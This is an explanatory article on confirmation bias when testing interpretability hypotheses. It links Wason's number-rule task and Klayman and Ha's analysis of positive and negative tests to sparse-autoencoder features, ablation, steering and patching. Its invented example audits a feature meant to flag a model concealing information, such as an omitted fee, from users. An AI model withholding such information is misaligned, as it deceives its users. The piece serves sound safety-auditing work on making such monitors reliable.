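# Confirmation bias in testing hypotheses with interpretability tools

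## Experiments on models and the number-rule task

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of several decades of psychological research, defines it in roughly this way. The bias is a hazard for anyone who tests hypotheses, including researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations that produce it. A researcher examines a component of a language model, guesses what it does, then changes the component and watches the output. If she chooses only changes and inputs for which she expects her guess to hold, she can get a long run of successes even if the guess is wrong, and a safety audit built on it will be wrong too.

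### How researchers test a claim about a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises these lists through a series of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token.

A feature is a direction in the space of a model's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers commonly look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The list typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a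 survey of interpretability methods. Each entry has its own direction, and the feature "fires" on a piece of text when its entry rises above zero. A researcher or another language model reads the texts on which a feature fires and guesses a label for it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats every feature description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves.

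Reading activations shows what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. For example, a later layer may cancel the effect of a feature that fires strongly. Researchers therefore intervene on a component to find out what it contributes. Four such interventions will come up repeatedly.

In an input edit, the experimenter rewrites the prompt, keeping as much of it the same as possible, and checks whether the feature still fires or the answer changes.

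In ablation, she sets a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and sees how far the behaviour weakens.

In steering, the experimenter adds a feature's direction to the activation while the model generates text, and checks whether the output moves towards the concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes this as replacing the activation h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α is the strength she chooses.

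In activation patching, the experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match the first run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method to non-experts with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and one position replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers usually repeat the swap across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention,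 causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

When these interventions target the output, the experimenter measures how much they change a score, such as the probability of "Rome". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes patching, ablation and steering as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour "on a specified distribution". This qualifier means that the result holds for the kind of input the experimenter chose to test.

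### Wason's experiment

The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that scientific hypotheses differ from other claims because they can be refuted. The psychologist Peter Wason wanted to know whether people try to refute their own hypotheses. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. He told each student that the numbers 2-4-6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind, and that the rule concerned the relation between the three numbers, not their size. To discover the rule, the student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said after each set whether it conformed. The record stayed in view on a sheet, so students didn't have to remember earlier answers.

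Wason told students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they found the right one, gave up or went past 45 minutes. The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

Here is the full run of one student, a woman of 19 in her first year, with her reasons shortened.

| What she wrote | Her reason | Wason's answer |
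|---|---|---|
| 1-3-5 | Add two each time | Yes |
| 16-18-20 | To test a progression of two | Yes |
| 99-101-103 | The same, with odd numbers | Yes |
| *Rule: a progression of adding two* | | *Wrong* |
| 1-5-9 | The middle number is the average of the outer two | Yes |
| *Rule: the middle number is the mean of the outer two* | | *Wrong* |
| 6-10-14 | The first gap, added to the second number, gives the third | Yes |
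| 7-11-15 | To test this theory | Yes |
| 2-25-48 | To test this theory | Yes |
| *Rule: the first gap, added to the second number, gives the third* | | *Wrong* |
| 7-9-11 | None recorded | Yes |
| 11-12-13 | None recorded | Yes |
| 12-9-8 | None recorded | No |
| 77-75-71 | None recorded | No |
| *Gives up after 45 minutes* | | |

Her first seven triples were all evenly spaced, and all got a "yes". Any evenly spaced rising triple also fits the correct rule, rising numbers, so she could never have got a "no" this way. Her third rule only reworded her second, but she tested it as if it were new. She tried uneven gaps only at the end, in two descending triples, and got the "no" she would have expected from her own rule. A rising triple with uneven gaps, such as 1-2-9, would have got a "yes" and disproved every rule she had proposed.

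By contrast, a second-year student got the rule right on her first attempt, after nine triples and 16 minutes. She began with 3-6-9 and an idea about multiples, but soon wrote 2-5-10 to check that the first number didn't have to divide the second. Then she tried 10-6-4 to see whether the order mattered.

Six of the 29 students gave the correct rule at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. Of the 22, ten were right at their next announcement, three made no further announcement, and nine announced at least one more wrong rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on a version of the task, counts 21 of the 29 students as eventually finding the rule. So most students could solve the problem, but most did not find out that they were wrong until Wason told them.

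To measure how the students had tested their ideas, Wason compared each written reason with the triple it accompanied and with every later triple, and counted how many triples were compatible with the reasons and how many were not. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right first time and 0.24 among the 22 who were not. Fifteen of those 22 wrote no incompatible triples. The 22 also stopped testing sooner, after 3.68 triples on average, compared with 8.0 for the successful six. For 18 of the 22, the reason given for the first triple reappeared as all or part of the first rule announced.

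The gap is large and would rarely arise by chance (Wason gives a p-value of 0.0002), but it has limits as evidence. One group has only six people, and the index rises whenever a student drops one idea for another, whether or not they meant to test anything, because later triples then conflict with earlier reasons. Nickerson recounts a related objection that Norman Wetherick raised in 1962. A student who writes 3-5-7 may be trying to confirm "numbers rising by two" or to rule out "rising even numbers", so we can't tell whether the test was an attempt at refutation without knowing which hypothesis the student had in mind.

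Wason answered with new analyses and further experiments. In one experiment, published in 1968, he asked students who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong. Most replied that they would go on producing examples that fitted their rule, according to the obituary *Peter Wason (1924–2003)* (Evans and Johnson-Laird, 2003). This is harder to explain away than the original index, because Wason asked directly for a way to detect an error and the method they offered could not have detected theirs. The rate of immediate success has also stayed low. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* puts it at about 20% across a series of studies, close to Wason's six in 29.

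### Positive and negative tests

Wason described his students as seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, proposed a more neutral description that separates the kind of test from the motive for running it. A positive test uses a case where the hypothesis predicts the effect, such as 6-8-10 for a student who believes the rule is "increasing by two". A negative test uses a case where the hypothesis predicts no effect, such as 2-4-7 for the same student. The habit of choosing mostly positive tests is called a positive test strategy.

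A result is disconfirming if it contradicts the hypothesis, which happens when a positive test gets a "no" or a negative test gets a "yes". In the 2-4-6 task, a positive test of "increasing by two" always gets a "yes", because every triple that fits the student's rule also fits the true one. To expose her mistake, she needs a negative test that gets a "yes", meaning a triple that breaks her rule but fits the true one. Wason noted that 6-4-2 doesn't do this, because it gets a "no", which is consistent with "increasing by two".

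Wason designed the task to have this structure and chose a starting triple that suggests rules that are too narrow. The task therefore shows that a positive test strategy can fail, but not how often it does, since positive tests are a sensible choice in many other situations.

### A feature that seems to detect concealment

The same problem can arise in a safety audit. In an invented example, an auditor examining a language model before its release finds a sparse autoencoder feature that fires on several transcripts where the model withheld something from the user. In one of them, the operator's instructions mentioned a cancellation fee, the user asked about costs, and the model left the fee out. She hypothesizes that the feature fires when the model conceals information from its user. If she is right, the developer could use the feature as an alarm. The premise is fairly realistic, since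 *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) mentions features that fire on deception-related concepts among the safety applications of sparse autoencoders.

The researcher writes twenty new prompts in which the model has information to withhold, and the feature fires on all of them. When she ablates the feature, the model withholds less, and when she steers with it, the answers become evasive. These are all positive tests, and all of them succeed.

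Suppose the feature actually fires whenever the conversation contains confidential material, whether or not the model reveals it. All twenty of her prompts contained such material, so the feature would still have fired on every one. Adding a direction that represents confidentiality might well make a model guarded, and removing it might make the model more open. Her hypothesis would then be too narrow, like guessing "increasing by two" when the rule is "increasing", and more prompts of the same sort would not reveal the mistake. A negative test could. For example, she might give the model a password, have the password's owner ask for it, and check whether the feature fires while the model answers truthfully. If her hypothesis is right, it will not.

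Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a feature's label as weakly supported when it rests only on selected examples that make the feature fire, and as moderately supported when it also predicts the feature's behaviour on unseen positive and negative examples. Stronger support requires counterexamples and "hard negatives", which are cases that closely resemble positive examples but lack the property the label describes.

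### Three things called confirmation bias

The auditor has so far gone wrong only in her choice of tests. Psychologists also use "confirmation bias" for two other failings.

Confirmation bias can also lead an auditor to read unclear results as support. For example, the feature might fire weakly while the model gives a short answer to a harmless question, and the auditor might decide that the model must have been holding something back. Nickerson describes an experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a wealthy background judged her performance to be above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a poor one judged it to be below. Since the viewers hadn't chosen the evidence, the bias came from how they interpreted it.

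The other is keeping a belief after its support has gone, which psychologists call belief perseverance. In a study by Lee Ross and colleagues, also in Nickerson's review, people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and received feedback unrelated to their answers. The researchers then told them that the feedback was arbitrary. Those told they were doing well still rated their ability higher than those told they were doing badly. Wason saw something similar when students reworded a rejected rule and offered it again, and he compared them to people who blame a failed spell on its pronunciation. The auditor would be doing the same if she saw the feature fire during an honest disclosure and relabelled it "potential concealment".

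These failings can occur separately. McKenzie argues in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* that lopsided testing need not make testers overconfident if they allow for it when weighing the results. On this view, Wason's students went wrong by running positive tests and then forgetting what those tests had left unchecked. An auditor who runs twenty positive tests on a feature makes no false claim if she reports that she doesn't know how it behaves elsewhere.

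What follows still focuses mainly on the choice of tests, because the errors it causes are hard to correct afterwards. A colleague who distrusts the auditor's reading of a faint signal can re-examine the data, but he can't learn from them what the feature does in cases that nobody tried.

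## How to choose between positive and negative tests

The auditor in the invented example ran twenty positive tests on her concealment feature and no negative ones. Whether this was a mistake depends on how the cases where she expects the feature to fire overlap with the cases where it does, which is what she is trying to find out. Klayman and Ha showed that she can still make a reasoned guess about which kind of test is more likely to expose an error.

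### Five ways a hypothesis can relate to the truth

Their analysis uses two sets. The hypothesised set, H, contains every case where the hypothesis predicts the effect. The target set, T, contains every case where the effect occurs. For a student in Wason's number task who believes the rule is "increasing by two", H is all triples that rise by two and T is all triples that would get a "yes". For the auditor, H is all conversations in which the model conceals something from its user, and T is all conversations in which the feature fires.

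The hypothesis is right only if H and T are the same set. Positive tests use cases inside H, and negative tests use cases outside it. The two sets can be related in five ways, shown here for the student's guess.

| How H and T relate | A true rule that would produce this | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H lies inside T | Increasing numbers | Never refutes | Can refute: 2-4-7 gets a "yes" |
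| T lies inside H | Consecutive even numbers | Can refute: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Never refutes |
| H and T partly overlap | Three even numbers | Can refute: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Can refute: 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
| H and T share no cases | Decreasing numbers | Always refutes | Can refute: 9-5-1 gets a "yes" |
| H and T are the same | Increasing by two | Never refutes | Never refutes |

The student can rule out decreasing numbers, since 2-4-6 belongs to both sets, but she can't tell which of the other relations holds. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) built a test for language models in which H tends to lie inside T, as it did for Wason's students. They chose this relation because accepted theories often turn out to be special cases of broader ones, as Newtonian mechanics did after relativity.

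Klayman and Ha conclude that advice to "seek disconfirmation" can mean either testing cases where the hypothesis predicts no effect or testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. In Wason's task, these are the same cases. But if the true rule were "consecutive even numbers" and a student's hypothesis were broader, she would never discover her mistake by testing only cases that her hypothesis excludes.

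### The odds of refuting a wrong hypothesis

Let p(h) be the share of all cases that lie in H, and p(t) the share that lie in T. A positive test, picked at random from H, refutes the hypothesis with probability z⁺. A negative test, picked at random from outside H, refutes it with probability z⁻, which is related to z⁺.

The cases outside H make up 1 − p(h) of the total, and a fraction z⁻ of them lie in T. So the share of all cases that lie in T but outside H is z⁻(1 − p(h)). The rest of T must lie inside H, which makes the overlap of the two sets p(t) − z⁻(1 − p(h)). A positive test succeeds when its case falls in this overlap, and refutes the hypothesis otherwise:

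z⁺ = 1 − [p(t) − z⁻(1 − p(h))] / p(h)

Multiplying out gives Klayman and Ha's equation:

z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ (1 − p(h))/p(h)

If H and T are equally large, p(t)/p(h) is 1 and the equation simplifies to z⁺ = z⁻ (1 − p(h))/p(h). When each set covers 2% of cases, the multiplier is 0.98/0.02, so a positive test is 49 times as likely as a negative one to refute a wrong hypothesis. This is because H wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly excludes, and the same number of errors is a larger share of the 2% of cases inside H than of the 98% outside it. The advantage disappears when each set covers half of all cases, and reverses above that.

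Klayman and Ha think H and T are usually both small and similar in size. People mostly want to explain uncommon things (Klayman and Ha's example is schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of people), and they rarely take a hypothesis seriously if it obviously covers far too much or too little. A positive test is more likely than a negative test to disprove a wrong hypothesis whenever H is at least as large as T and covers less than half of all cases.

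When H is smaller than T, as in Wason's task, the choice of test depends on how much the two overlap. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, and only one is ascending, so about one random triple in six fits the true rule. Far fewer rise by two. A student who guessed "rises by two" and tested ten random triples would have had about an 84% chance of finding at least one that broke her rule and still got a "yes".

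### Three versions of the concealment feature

The following numbers are invented. Suppose first that the model conceals something in 2% of its conversations, that everything it conceals is confidential, and that the feature fires whenever confidential material is present, which is in 10% of conversations. H then lies inside T, and positive tests never refute the hypothesis. A random negative test refutes it with probability 0.08/0.98, or 8.2%. The chance that at least one of ten such tests refutes it is 1 − (1 − 0.082)¹⁰, or about 57%.

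Now suppose that the feature responds to evasive wording. The model conceals something in 2% of conversations, and half of these concealments are worded evasively while the rest are plain omissions. It also answers evasively in 2% of conversations, and half of these answers conceal something while the rest come from honest uncertainty. A positive test refutes the hypothesis 50% of the time and a random negative test only 1% of the time. The auditor would need 68 random negative tests to have the same chance of refuting the hypothesis as with one positive test. This assumes that she picks her concealments at random. If all her prompts push the model towards evasive wording, every positive test can support the hypothesis even though it is false.

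In the final version, the sizes from the first are reversed, so the model conceals something in 10% of conversations and the feature fires in 2%, only when the concealed item is a price. T lies inside H, so a positive test refutes the hypothesis 80% of the time and a negative test never does. Two random positive tests would almost certainly be enough to refute it.

Positive tests fail badly only in the first version, and that result depends on nearly complete overlap. If the sizes stay at 2% and 10% but the overlap varies, the equation gives both kinds of test the same 8.3% chance of finding a counterexample when the feature fires in about 92% of concealments. If it fires in fewer than that, positive tests are the better choice, even though T is five times as large as H.

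The auditor can also use this to decide when to stop running positive tests. If each random positive test had an 8.3% chance of failing, 35 of them would all succeed less than 5% of the time. So a long run of successes can't prove the hypothesis, but it is good evidence that more positive tests won't refute it and that she should look elsewhere.

### Which mistake matters more

The choice depends on which mistakes matter most, as well as on the odds of a refutation, because positive and negative tests reveal different mistakes. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people, so she should check on those she judged competent. In their other example, a doctor facing a serious contagious disease should check the people he judged healthy.

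Positive tests reveal concealments that the feature misses, and negative tests reveal false alarms. If the developer wants an alarm that catches every concealment, the claim to test is "whenever the model conceals something, the feature fires". False alarms can't refute that claim, though they may make the alarm tiresome to use. If the developer plans to treat each firing as proof of concealment, the claim is "whenever the feature fires, the model is concealing something", and the auditor should look for false alarms.

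People often miss this difference when the claim is abstract. Klayman and Ha discuss a puzzle in which participants choose what to check to test a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Participants do much better when the rule is "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". Most people see that they should check the beer drinkers and the under-19s, and that a 30-year-old with a cola doesn't matter. An auditor testing the alarm would likewise check conversations where the model conceals something and conversations where the feature did not activate.

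### Starting from the firing

To check the conversations in which the feature was inactive, the auditor has to work in the opposite direction, first picking a conversation by whether the feature activated and then finding out whether the model concealed anything. Klayman and Ha call this a target test.

Target tests are most useful when no positive test could reveal the mistake, as in the first version of the example. There, the feature fires in 10% of conversations, and the model conceals something in only a fifth of those. If the auditor reads one conversation at random from those where the feature fires, she has an 80% chance of finding no concealment and so catching the mistake. A random negative test would catch it 8.2% of the time.

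Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy includes both testing cases where one expects the effect and examining cases where it is known to have occurred. In their example, meteorologists study both the places where they expect tornadoes and the places where tornadoes have struck. Together, the two habits can reveal both kinds of mistake, which is the main reason the strategy works as well as it does.

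Interpretability researchers already run a version of this test when they read the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, but those texts are a poor sample of T. If confidential material makes the feature fire and concealment makes it fire more strongly, the top twenty examples may all show concealment. The auditor should sample from all the firings, including weak ones, and leave out the texts she based her label on, since the label was bound to fit those.

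She can also measure p(t) directly, which is hard for an astronomer wondering which stars have planets, by running the model on a large sample of ordinary conversations and counting how often the feature fires. Estimating p(h) takes more work, because someone has to judge whether each conversation involves concealment, but a few hundred judgements give a rough figure. If the feature fires in 10% of conversations and the model conceals something in 2%, the hypothesis is wrong, because the two sets of conversations differ in size. Matching sizes would be only weak evidence for the hypothesis, as the evasive-wording example shows.

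### Where common interpretability tests fit

The same scheme applies to interventions such as ablation or steering. H is then the set of prompts where the hypothesis predicts that the intervention will change the model's behaviour, and T is the set where it does.

| What the auditor does | Kind of test | Result that counts against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reads texts on which the feature fires | Target test | The model concealed nothing |
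| Writes prompts that should make the feature fire | Positive | The model conceals something and the feature stays silent |
| Writes near misses, such as an honest answer about a secret | Negative | The feature fires |
| Ablates the feature while the model is concealing something | Positive, for necessity | The model goes on concealing it |
| Steers with the feature while the model is being open | Positive, for sufficiency | The model stays open |
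| Ablates or steers during unrelated work, such as translation | Negative | The translation changes as well |

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behavior, and steering tests whether it is sufficient. If the model still conceals things after the ablation, it can do so without the feature, though the feature may still contribute when it is present. If steering makes the model secretive when it otherwise would not be, the feature is sufficient to produce secrecy at that strength and on those prompts. An auditor who has done both tests may feel that she has covered everything.

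She has still run only positive tests. Suppose that ablating the feature makes every answer shorter and vaguer. The model would then give away less about everything, and any measure of concealment would move. Here T is nearly every prompt, H is a small part of it, and no number of concealment prompts will show the problem. Ablating the feature during a translation would show it at once. (An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason on the very prompts where the auditor expects it to work, and she needs controls for that.)

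Real features are noisier than number rules. A feature may sometimes fire for no reason anyone can find, so one failed test doesn't refute a hypothesis about it. Klayman and Ha account for this with an error rate, e, which is how often a test would fail even if the hypothesis were the best one possible. If P is the tester's confidence that the hypothesis is the best one, and z is how often she expects the test to fail, the test will shift her confidence by 2(z − e)P on average.

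For example, suppose the auditor is 50% confident in her hypothesis. She expects 25% of positive tests to fail, and thinks 5% would fail from noise even if she were right. Each positive test will then shift her confidence by 20 percentage points on average. She expects 12% of negative tests to fail, and thinks 10% would fail from noise, so each negative test will shift her confidence by only 2 points on average. The advice is therefore much the same as before, which is to choose the test whose chance of failing is furthest above the noise.

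Noise also gives her a reason to repeat a positive test that has already succeeded. *Search for Invariance*, a chapter on positive testing and causal learning, argues that people need such repetition to find out how reliably a cause produces its effect. The difference between an alarm that catches 60% of concealments and one that catches 99% matters, but she can't distinguish them from a single success.

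### When positive testing is the best strategy

Klayman and Ha's equation concerns one hypothesis at a time, but a tester usually faces many possible rules, most of which she hasn't thought of. In *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, Navarro and Perfors (2011) worked out which question would lead her to the true rule soonest.

Every answer eliminates the rules that predicted the opposite, so the ideal question splits the remaining rules in half. If 16 of 32 equally likely rules predict "yes", 16 will remain whatever the answer. If only two predict "yes", the answer will probably be "no", leaving 30. By the paper's measure, the even split reduces the tester's uncertainty from 5 bits to 4, while the uneven split reduces it to about 4.7 on average.

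Navarro and Perfors call a rule sparse if it covers less than half of all possible cases. If most rules are sparse, most of them predict "no" for a randomly chosen case, so testing that case will probably rule out few rules. The tester can't count rules she hasn't thought of, but she can pick a case where her own hypothesis predicts "yes", which moves the split between rules predicting "yes" and "no" a little closer to even. Positive testing is therefore close to the best available strategy until she can list all the remaining rules. She should then test cases for which about half of the listed rules predict "yes".

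Perfors and Navarro (2009), in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, simulated a search for the right rule among 128 random rules, each covering about a fifth of 50 possible cases. The simulated learner could track seven rules at once. Positive testing eliminated wrong rules faster than negative testing and was much more likely to find the right one within a given number of questions. Asking questions that split the seven tracked rules in half was slightly better still at finding the right one.

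They also asked 16 people to list rules that pick out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The participants listed 70 rules, and 83% of those listed by more than one person covered at most a fifth of the numbers. The 2011 paper's explanation is that people favour categories whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders, and it is easier to find a few very similar things than many. Labels for features are usually ordinary concepts, so they are probably sparse too, and sparse autoencoders keep nearly all of a model's features inactive at any moment.

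Austerweil and Griffiths proved a stronger result for a narrower situation in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011). They considered hypotheses that each predict exactly one next event in a sequence, and assumed that people test the hypothesis they think most probable. Under these conditions, positive testing is optimal both for gaining information and for refuting the current hypothesis. A label such as "concealment" is much less specific, since it fits a great many conversations.

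These results don't justify the auditor's twenty positive tests. Navarro and Perfors assume in their calculation that the rules are independent, so a case that fits one rule is no more likely than other cases to fit another. Rival explanations of a feature are rarely independent. Concealment, confidential material, evasive wording and talk of money often appear in the same conversations, so a typical concealment prompt fits all four explanations and rules out none of them. Perfors and Navarro list related hypotheses among the cases where a tester can improve on positive testing.

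### How people choose tests and interventions

People adjust their testing to the sizes of the sets, at least somewhat. Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014), in *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*, analysed data from 180 people who sorted 64 drawings of plankton into those rich and those poor in an invented substance. The researchers told participants whether 25%, 50% or 75% were rich, and let them ask for labelled examples of either kind. Most people asked for both kinds equally, but the others' preferences shifted towards the rarer kind. Across all conditions, 52% of requests were for the rich kind, a slight preference for positive examples that the task gave people no reason to have.

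Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors (2016), in *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search*, also found that people asked for less positive evidence as hypotheses grew larger, and preferred negative evidence when hypotheses were very large. People seem to adapt less well when they have to pick the exact case themselves, as an auditor does when she writes her own prompts. Hendrickson, Perfors and Navarro (2014), in *Adaptive information source selection during hypothesis testing*, cite earlier evidence that people making such choices tend to favor positive tests and respond less to the size of the hypothesis.

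*Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis, 2014) reports the experiments closest to her work. In them, 105 people saw a computer chip with three components and two possible wiring diagrams, one of which was correct. Participants could switch on one component at a time and see which others lit up, as often as they liked, before choosing a diagram. Each link worked 80% of the time. Every intervention cost ten cents of a possible one-dollar bonus, so people had a reason to choose each one carefully.

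Suppose that in one diagram A switches on B and B switches on C, while in another A switches on both B and C. Switching on A is the obvious positive test, because it can activate every link in either diagram. But it gives little evidence about which diagram is right, since B and C will usually switch on in both. Switching on B is more useful, because if C then switches on, only the first diagram can be correct.

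Participants chose the correct diagram 87% of the time, usually after one or two interventions. A mixture of preferences for positive tests and for informative tests explained their choice of interventions better than either preference alone. The proportions varied from person to person, and people who leaned towards informative interventions were more accurate.

In a second experiment, 122 people first worked through 20 new problems. For one group, positive testing worked poorly on these problems. An ideal learner who relied on it would have been right 62% of the time after one intervention, compared with 91% for a learner who chose the most informative one. For the other group, the figures were 93% and 95%. Both groups then received the 20 problems from the first experiment, and the group for whom positive testing had worked poorly chose more informative interventions. *Strategies to intervene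 on causal systems are adaptively selected* (Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis, 2015) added a third experiment, in which people relied more on positive testing under time pressure.

So people can choose informative interventions, and they do so more often after positive tests have proved unhelpful. Auditors may rarely have that experience. The participants could see both diagrams throughout, whereas an auditor has to think of the rival explanation herself, often against a deadline. If she has misread a feature and it passes the wrong tests, the results won't reveal her mistake.

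### Choosing the next test

If the auditor can name a rival explanation, her next test should be a discriminating test, one for which the two explanations predict different results. This test can be either positive or negative. To separate concealment from confidential material, she needs a negative test, such as one in which the model answers honestly about a password. If confidentiality is the true explanation, this test will refute her hypothesis every time, while a random negative test would do so 8.2% of the time. To separate concealment from evasive wording, she can use a positive test in which the model gives a crisp, confident answer that leaves out a fee. Klayman and Ha describe a question that fails to discriminate. Interviewers testing whether someone was an extrovert asked what the person would do to liven up a party, and introverts gave much the same answers as extroverts.

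If she can't name a rival, she should compare how often the feature fires with how often the model conceals something, then examine random samples of firings and of concealments. A failure in either sample will usually suggest a rival, and she can go back to discriminating tests. The sampling should be random, even though following a theory feels more scientific. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) discusses simulations in which artificial scientists chose experiments to confirm a theory, to refute one or to settle a disagreement. Their theories fitted the data they had collected but did worse on a representative sample of the world, which they could not have detected from their own data.

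Once a few dozen random cases of each kind have all succeeded, more random cases will rarely reveal a mistake. The remaining mistakes are probably uncommon, so the auditor should spend her effort on near misses, which are conversations that resemble a concealment in every way she can think of but in which nothing is concealed.

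## Controls for misleading intervention results

An intervention can mislead the auditor even when she has chosen her prompts well. A patch or a steering vector can change a model's behaviour through a pathway the model never uses on its own, and an ablation can leave the behaviour intact even though the component matters. She therefore needs controls, which are comparison runs without her proposed mechanism. If the effect appears in those runs too, it is not evidence for her explanation.

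### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching a whole activation shows only roughly where information is located. To find the single direction that carries a concept, researchers patch just the part of the activation that lies along a candidate direction. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, uses an optimiser to adjust the direction until the patch produces the output that the hypothesis predicts.

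Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is always zero, but raising it by 1 would raise the output by 2. Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output, so it alone produces the network's result. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5).

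Suppose an experimenter patches from the second run into the first, along a direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally. The patch adds 2 to each unit, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, but only because the patch used a difference in unit 1, which normally has no effect, to activate unit 2, which is normally inactive. The experimenter would be wrong to conclude from this output that units 1 and 2 carry the input.

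Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They used sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model completes with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and found no significant role for the block of neurons in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside that block and another in the residual stream, the activation the layer passes on. The table shows the average drop in the model's preference for the right name. A drop of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name.

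| What they patched | Neuron block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, minus its causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Makelov and colleagues found that most of the effect in the neuron block depended on a part of the direction that has no connection to the output. Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The residual-stream direction kept its effect under both checks. They even found an effective direction in the block after replacing its weights with random numbers.

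Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They calculated that removing the disconnected part would also count against unit 3 of the small network, because patching it gives 5 before the removal and only 1.8 after. That drop occurs only if the trimmed direction isn't rescaled. Rescaled to length 1, it gives 5 again, but so does the trimmed version of the false direction, so the check can't tell them apart in this network. They also noted that patching the neuron block flipped the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components can share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the preference, even if this rarely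 flips the answer alone.

Comparing the direction with the whole activation avoids the dispute over disconnected parts. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) made this comparison the standard control for trained directions. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect reflects what the model itself passes on at that place. Across six small models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one film review, copying the whole activation at a verb moved the model's verdict by 9% of the effect of switching the entire input, while the trained direction moved it by 86%. A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation if the rest of the activation has an opposing effect. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole activation's effect instead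 of making the predicted output as likely as possible.

They advise researchers to report the effect of a trained direction alongside the effect of the whole activation. If the whole activation has no effect at some place, a trained direction's effect there is no evidence that the model uses that place. However, this check compares only the sizes of the effects. In the three-unit network, copying all three units also gives 5, so the false direction passes. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust looks inflated, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation. So when a direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, the size of its effect can't count as evidence, but the direction isn't necessarily wrong.

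### Random directions and off-target prompts

Dormant pathways are one case of a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common kinds of intervention all produced activations unlike those the model produces on ordinary inputs. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others trigger computations that ordinary inputs never do, and the resulting behaviour can still agree with the hypothesis. Penalising unnatural activations during training reduced the differences in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy, but Grant and colleagues offer this only as a first step.

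Steering is especially prone to misleading results because experimenters often make large changes to a model's activations. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. If the auditor steers with her concealment feature and the answers turn evasive, any change of that size might have had the same effect. To check, she can add random directions of equal length at the same place and count the evasive answers again. She should also try the directions of unrelated features, because most random directions may have little effect on the model. If steering with a cookery feature makes the answers just as evasive, her result is not evidence about concealment.

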